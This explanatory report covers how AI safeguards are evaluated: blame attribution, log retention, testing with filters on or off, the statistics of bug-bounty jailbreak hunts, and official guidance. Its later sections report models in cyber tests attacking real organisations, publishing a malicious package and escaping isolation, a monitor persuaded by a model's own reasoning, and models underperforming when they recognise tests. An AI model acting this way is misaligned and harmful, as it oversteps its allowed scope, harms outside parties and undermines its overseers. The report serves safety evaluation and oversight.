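A judge has to detect a failure before it can assign blame. In the same study, a judge based on a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model labeled 99% of runs as failures. It was right about 90% of the time because 596 of the 660 runs had failed, but its confidence in each verdict was no better than chance at ranking failures above successes.

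Better labels of what caused each failure may help. *ReCast* (2026) describes 12,326 failed runs with known causes. Each was made by inserting one error into a successful run, and was kept only if the result changed to failure. Inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, however. Many of the published figures come from older judges such as GPT-4o, so the best models of late 2026 may well do better.

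People don't fully agree either. Chen and colleagues' annotators, working independently, had an agreement score of 0.72 on which agent was to blame and 0.64 on which step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Part of the difficulty is defining blame. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, if one agent invents a fact and another whose job is to check facts lets it through, the checker is responsible. By the same logic, if a model writes something harmful and an output filter misses it, the filter is responsible. A developer who wants to improve the model would still want to know which component wrote the harmful text.

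Much of the guesswork in assigning credit and blame is unnecessary for rule layers, because the software can log each filter decision exactly, with its time and score. A judge model is useful mainly for the remaining questions, such as where a single model went wrong in a long piece of work.

### The costs of keeping records

Complete records contain private conversations, and records of overrides may be more sensitive than most. A company that studies its false positives reads questions from people who did nothing wrong, such as users asking a chatbot about their symptoms. If it also saves the answers its filters blocked, it collects text it considers too dangerous to release.

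Deleting records early is also a problem, because a bug in a program may take months to appear. Anthropic's 30-day retention period was already too long for ARC Prize, but once the records are deleted, nobody can check whether Fable 5 or a substitute wrote the code unless the customer kept a record.

A company can reduce the conflict by keeping different fields for different lengths of time. The layer's decision, score and version, and the name of the answering model, take up little space and reveal much less than the conversation does. Graders need the full text, but only for a sample of cases. If experts grade a random sample of 400 flagged requests before the 30 days are up, they can estimate the share of false positives to within about five percentage points. The company can then delete the text and keep the grades.

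Anthropic uses a more private record to remember which model should continue a conversation. It stores a hash, a short code calculated from the text, instead of the text itself. A hash could also help with complaints, because if a user still has the conversation, the company can recalculate the hash and confirm that the copy is genuine. But the company can't recover the words from the hash, so nobody could grade the answer without the user's copy. Someone could still identify a short, common message by hashing likely guesses.

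Detailed records help attackers who can see them. If a filter returned its score with every refusal, an attacker could try a hundred wordings, keep the one with the lowest score and work from there, whereas a plain refusal doesn't show whether a new wording came closer to passing. Even the refusal's category hints at which classifier to avoid, though honest developers need it to fix their products. A provider can keep scores in its own logs and show them to outside auditors without returning them to customers.

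Anthropic also makes probing more expensive by charging for refusals that arrive before any output in three categories: biology, frontier AI development and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. As of September 2026, it says these are the categories where it measures few false positives. Early refusals in cybersecurity are free, presumably because too many honest programmers would otherwise be charged for requests the classifier blocked by mistake.

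## Should a safety claim be tested with safeguards on or off?

In June 2026 Anthropic concluded that the model inside Mythos 5 and Fable 5, without Fable 5's safeguards, could give significant help to well-resourced groups seeking biological weapons. It put the same model on general sale with those safeguards, which was compatible with the warning. A statement that a model is "safe" could refer to either configuration, and a test of one may reveal little about the other.

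### Matching the test to the claim

Suppose a company says its model won't help anyone build a weapon. If someone steals the weights, the company's filters no longer apply, because the thief runs the model on other computers. The thief can also train the model further until it stops refusing. To find out what help a thief could get from the model, evaluators need a *helpful-only* version, which has neither filters nor training to refuse harmful requests. They also have to try as hard as a thief would, or they will underestimate what the model can do.

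To learn what ordinary users are exposed to, an evaluator needs to test the complete product, including its hidden instructions, which affected conversations about suicide on Anthropic's chat website. The safeguards also have to be running everywhere the claim applies. For example, Anthropic's weapons classifiers were off for contractors' chats for eleven months, so results from a test with the classifiers on wouldn't apply to those chats. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, the company hadn't noticed the gap.

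Testing a claim about determined attackers requires the complete product and people who try to defeat its safeguards. In the launch tests where Fable 5 made no progress with cyberattacks, nobody tried to evade the safeguards. Those tests show that the classifiers detect open requests, which are much easier to detect than disguised ones.

| Who the claim is about | Filters | Training to refuse | Requests |
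|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with stolen weights | Off | Removed | Skilled attempts to get the most out of the model |
| Vetted customers | As in their version | Kept | Their professional work |
| Ordinary users | On | Kept | Typical traffic |
| Determined attackers | On | Kept | Deliberate attempts to get past the safeguards |

If experts who try hard can't get useful weapons help from the helpful-only version, that result also covers the other cases, because the filters have nothing to stop. A reassuring result with the filters on doesn't apply to stolen weights.

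### How Anthropic assigned the Fable 5 tests

For biology, Anthropic used an early helpful-only version of Mythos 5 when experts probed the model for dangerous help, in trials of how much it helps people plan an attack, and in automated tests about known weapons. Anthropic ran the automated tests about novel weapons on the final Mythos 5, which still has its safety training, because it judged that refusals wouldn't lower the scores. Even the helpful-only version sometimes considered refusing harmful tasks or doing worse work on them. Anthropic thinks this had little effect, but any effect would make the model look less capable than it is.

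One exercise used a harmless task in place of a dangerous one. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours with Mythos 5 to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist beat all three teams that had one. This would happen by chance one time in five if the two kinds of team were equally good, so it doesn't show that the teams without specialists were better. The result fits Anthropic's interpretation that the model made up for those teams' missing knowledge, but six teams are too few to rule out a real advantage for specialists.

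Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 falls below the company's threshold for novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thinks a highly capable state that made a determined effort could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's biological abilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights, though it doesn't believe such states currently prioritize this. Fable 5's classifiers don't protect against such theft, so the results with safeguards off describe a danger that exists regardless of how the public product behaves.

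For cybersecurity, Anthropic measured ability on Mythos 5, inferred most of Fable 5's results from Opus 4.8, and separately had people attack the classifiers. It also used Mythos 5 for the alignment assessment, which examines whether the model behaves as its developers intend. Mythos 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8 and slightly worse than Mythos Preview.

### When an alignment result carries over

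Anthropic applies the Mythos 5 alignment results to Fable 5 because the two have the same weights. This is sound for a request that no classifier flags, as long as the hidden instructions and tools are also the same, because the model then does the same computation in both products.

Testing with safeguards off is less sound once a classifier acts. If Fable 5 falls back to Opus 4.8, the user depends on the alignment of Opus 4.8, which may have to continue a task that Fable 5 planned. This is less worrying when the two models have similar results, as these do, but another developer's fallback model might be poorly tested. A block can also cause behaviour that wouldn't otherwise occur. An agent that can't run a command may stop, ask the user or look for a way around the block, and testers can see which it does only if the blocks are on.

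Internal steering and fine-tuning change the model's computation, so a result for the unmodified weights may not apply at all to the modified model. The original system card had a footnote about the alignment of models under the invisible safeguard. When Anthropic replaced that safeguard with a visible fallback, it removed the footnote as no longer relevant.

The same behaviour can carry different risks depending on who uses the model. Because Fable 5 was on general sale, Anthropic had to consider whether it might undermine research at other AI developers or decisions inside major governments. Those risks were out of scope for Mythos Preview, which only a small group could use.

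### What the attackers found

Before the launch, Anthropic ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. According to the launch announcement, it produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. A universal jailbreak lets someone use the model as if its safeguards were absent, whereas a narrower one works only in particular circumstances or takes new effort for each task. Professional testers hadn't found a universal jailbreak for long agent tasks either, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic's system card describes breaking the cyber safeguards as extremely difficult but not impossible.

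How much does a clean result in 1,000 hours establish? Suppose that testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate, and that finding one takes *m* hours of work on average. Then

chance of finding none in *T* hours = *e*^(−*T* ÷ *m*).

With *T* = 1,000, this chance drops below 5% if *m* is less than about 333 hours. The clean result is therefore good evidence that a universal jailbreak takes people like these testers more than about 333 hours on average, but weak evidence for any higher average. A popular product may face far more than 1,000 hours of attacks. The last column below assumes 50,000 hours, or ten hours each from 5,000 people.

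| Average hours needed to find a jailbreak | Chance that 1,000 test hours find none | Chance that 50,000 attack hours find at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 4% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 37% | almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 39% |

A safeguard in the third row would very probably pass the bug bounty and then fail after release. One failure may be enough, because whoever finds a jailbreak can share it.

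The formula also treats every hour as equal, which is unrealistic. A hundred testers who each give up after ten hours would miss a jailbreak that takes one person 60 hours of continuous work. The UK institute's quick progress suggests that an expert can do in one hour what would take ordinary testers many. Because the total number of hours reveals little on its own, a developer should also report who the testers were, what reward they were offered, how long each one worked, which version they attacked and how close they came to succeeding.

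The bounty result is more useful for judging casual attackers. Someone of the testers' average skill who spends ten hours trying probably has at most a 3% chance of success. Anthropic's stated aim is also to make jailbreaks take enough time and effort that it can detect and stop them before many people use them, rather than to make the system unbreakable. Whether it can do this depends on how fast it notices and closes a jailbreak, which can't be measured from failed attacks.

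Fable 5 illustrates the limits of a clean bug bounty result. Poireault reported that a jailbreak technique led to the US export controls on the model, apparently within days of its launch. The bug bounty had not ruled out that technique, whether or not it was universal.

### What official guidance asks for

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published a five-step set of principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve, describes them, gathers evidence that they are sufficient, plans further checks after release, and explains why the evidence and the plan are enough. The first step is easy to skip and probably matters most, because nobody can judge whether 1,000 hours of testing without a failure are enough until the developer specifies which attackers it wants to stop and how much time and skill they have.

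The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, is a voluntary set of commitments that developers can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. It calls for tests in both configurations. Under the Code, safeguards should withstand adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking, and independent evaluators should get access to both the most capable version on the market and a counterpart with the fewest safety measures, such as a helpful-only model.

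Tests with safeguards off and tests with safeguards on both matter. In the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues write that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. When a company can't show that its model lacks a dangerous ability, its case for release depends on the safeguards, and it needs direct evidence that they work.

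Bengio and colleagues also found that pre-release tests have become less reliable, because models more often recognise a test and exploit loopholes in it. Turning the safeguards off doesn't solve this, because a model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities may do worse than it could, which would look like inability.

### Why the source of safety matters

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. It gives three reasons: the models probably lack a strong ability to do harm without detection, severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and monitoring and other outside controls would probably prevent much of the remaining harm.

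METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the safeguards and alignment training. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. After seeing unpublished examples, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions.

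A hypothetical calculation shows why the reason for a low risk matters. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model could carry out a harmful plan in secret, a 10% chance that it would try if it could, and a 50% chance that monitoring would miss the attempt. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.1%. If a later model is 80% likely to be capable of such a plan, the risk rises to 4%, even though alignment and monitoring are as good as before. A company that had attributed the original 0.1% to its monitoring would not expect the increase.

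The reason a model is low-risk also determines how long it stays low-risk after being stolen. A model that lacks a dangerous capability will still lack it, at least until the thief improves the model. Good alignment lasts until the thief retrains the model, but the company's filters and monitoring stop applying immediately.

A model's limited ability can make it safe for only a short time. In June Anthropic judged that the dangers of automated research did not yet apply to Mythos 5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But it found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

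### The hazards of testing without safeguards

A model without safeguards can do damage during the test. The Axios article *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs after OpenAI disclosed that several of its own models had got into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

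Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of tests in which models had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. To measure the models' underlying ability, Anthropic left out the classifiers and monitoring of its public products, but the models still had their safety training. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests.

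In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed anything.

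In July Anthropic saw these incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September it had found a fourth incident and changed its view. Its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and to biased reasoning, meaning that a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing. Its audits before release had not detected misalignment this severe. The favourable alignment result in June was therefore incomplete even for the configuration that Anthropic had tested.

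The UK AI Security Institute had a similar experience, although it had deliberately turned on internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs (21%), in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests.

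Anthropic calculates that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked the three main incidents. That is reassuring about the public product, but testers measuring hacking ability have to turn off the classifiers, which would otherwise end the test. They can keep controls that limit where the model acts, such as a sealed network and a live monitor that stops the run when the model contacts a real address, because these still let the model attack the simulated targets.

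No single control is enough. OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, so even a properly sealed network can fail. In Anthropic's later tests, a monitor that read the models' reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor, too, accepted the model's argument that the model was in a simulation. A control that checks the address of each connection can't be persuaded by such an argument.

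Some tests without safeguards are illegal however well the evaluator contains them. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain that US law forbids developers to generate child sexual abuse imagery, even to find out whether a model can. Police are allowed to, but may lack the money or expertise. Developers therefore avoid such testing or use harmless substitutes. Kale and colleagues trained image models on separate pictures of blond people and of people with glasses, and the models could then produce blond people wearing glasses. So removing every example of a forbidden combination from its training data may not stop a model from producing it. The experiment can't show how a particular commercial model would respond to an illegal request, so claims about this kind of harm have to rest on less direct evidence.

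### What to retest after a change

A full set of tests after every small update would be slow and expensive, and some changes affect only one kind of claim.

| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| New or retrained weights | Ability and alignment with safeguards off, then the complete product with and without attackers |
| Retrained classifier or new threshold | Ordinary requests and attacks, with safeguards on |
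| New fallback model | Flagged requests, including tasks that it takes over midway |
| New hidden instructions | Ordinary use, especially sensitive conversations |
| New tools, or more computing time per answer | Ability with safeguards off, then attacks on the complete product |
| A new group of users | False positives and misses on that group's requests |
| A newly discovered jailbreak | The jailbreak and many variations of it, with safeguards on |

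When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology classifier in August, the June measurements of the model's ability remained valid, provided the weights hadn't changed. The June evidence about attacks on the biology safeguards was no longer valid, because attackers could now try to disguise a forbidden request as a newly permitted one. Old attacks are still worth repeating after such a change because a computer can run them automatically, but blocking them shows only that the system still stops what it stopped before.

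When Opus 5 replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback model for biology questions, correctly flagged requests began to receive more capable answers. The system could then give an attacker more help even if the classifier caught exactly the same requests as before. Retesting only the classifier would miss this, so the new fallback model needs its own test of dangerous abilities.

Anthropic's policy requires a published risk analysis when a new model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed. That is also a sensible time to repeat the tests with safeguards off. But a looser filter or a stronger fallback can give the public more capable outputs without a new frontier model, and neither change would meet that condition. The EU code's trigger is broader. It asks developers to update their assessment when they have reason to believe that their case for accepting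 the risk no longer holds.
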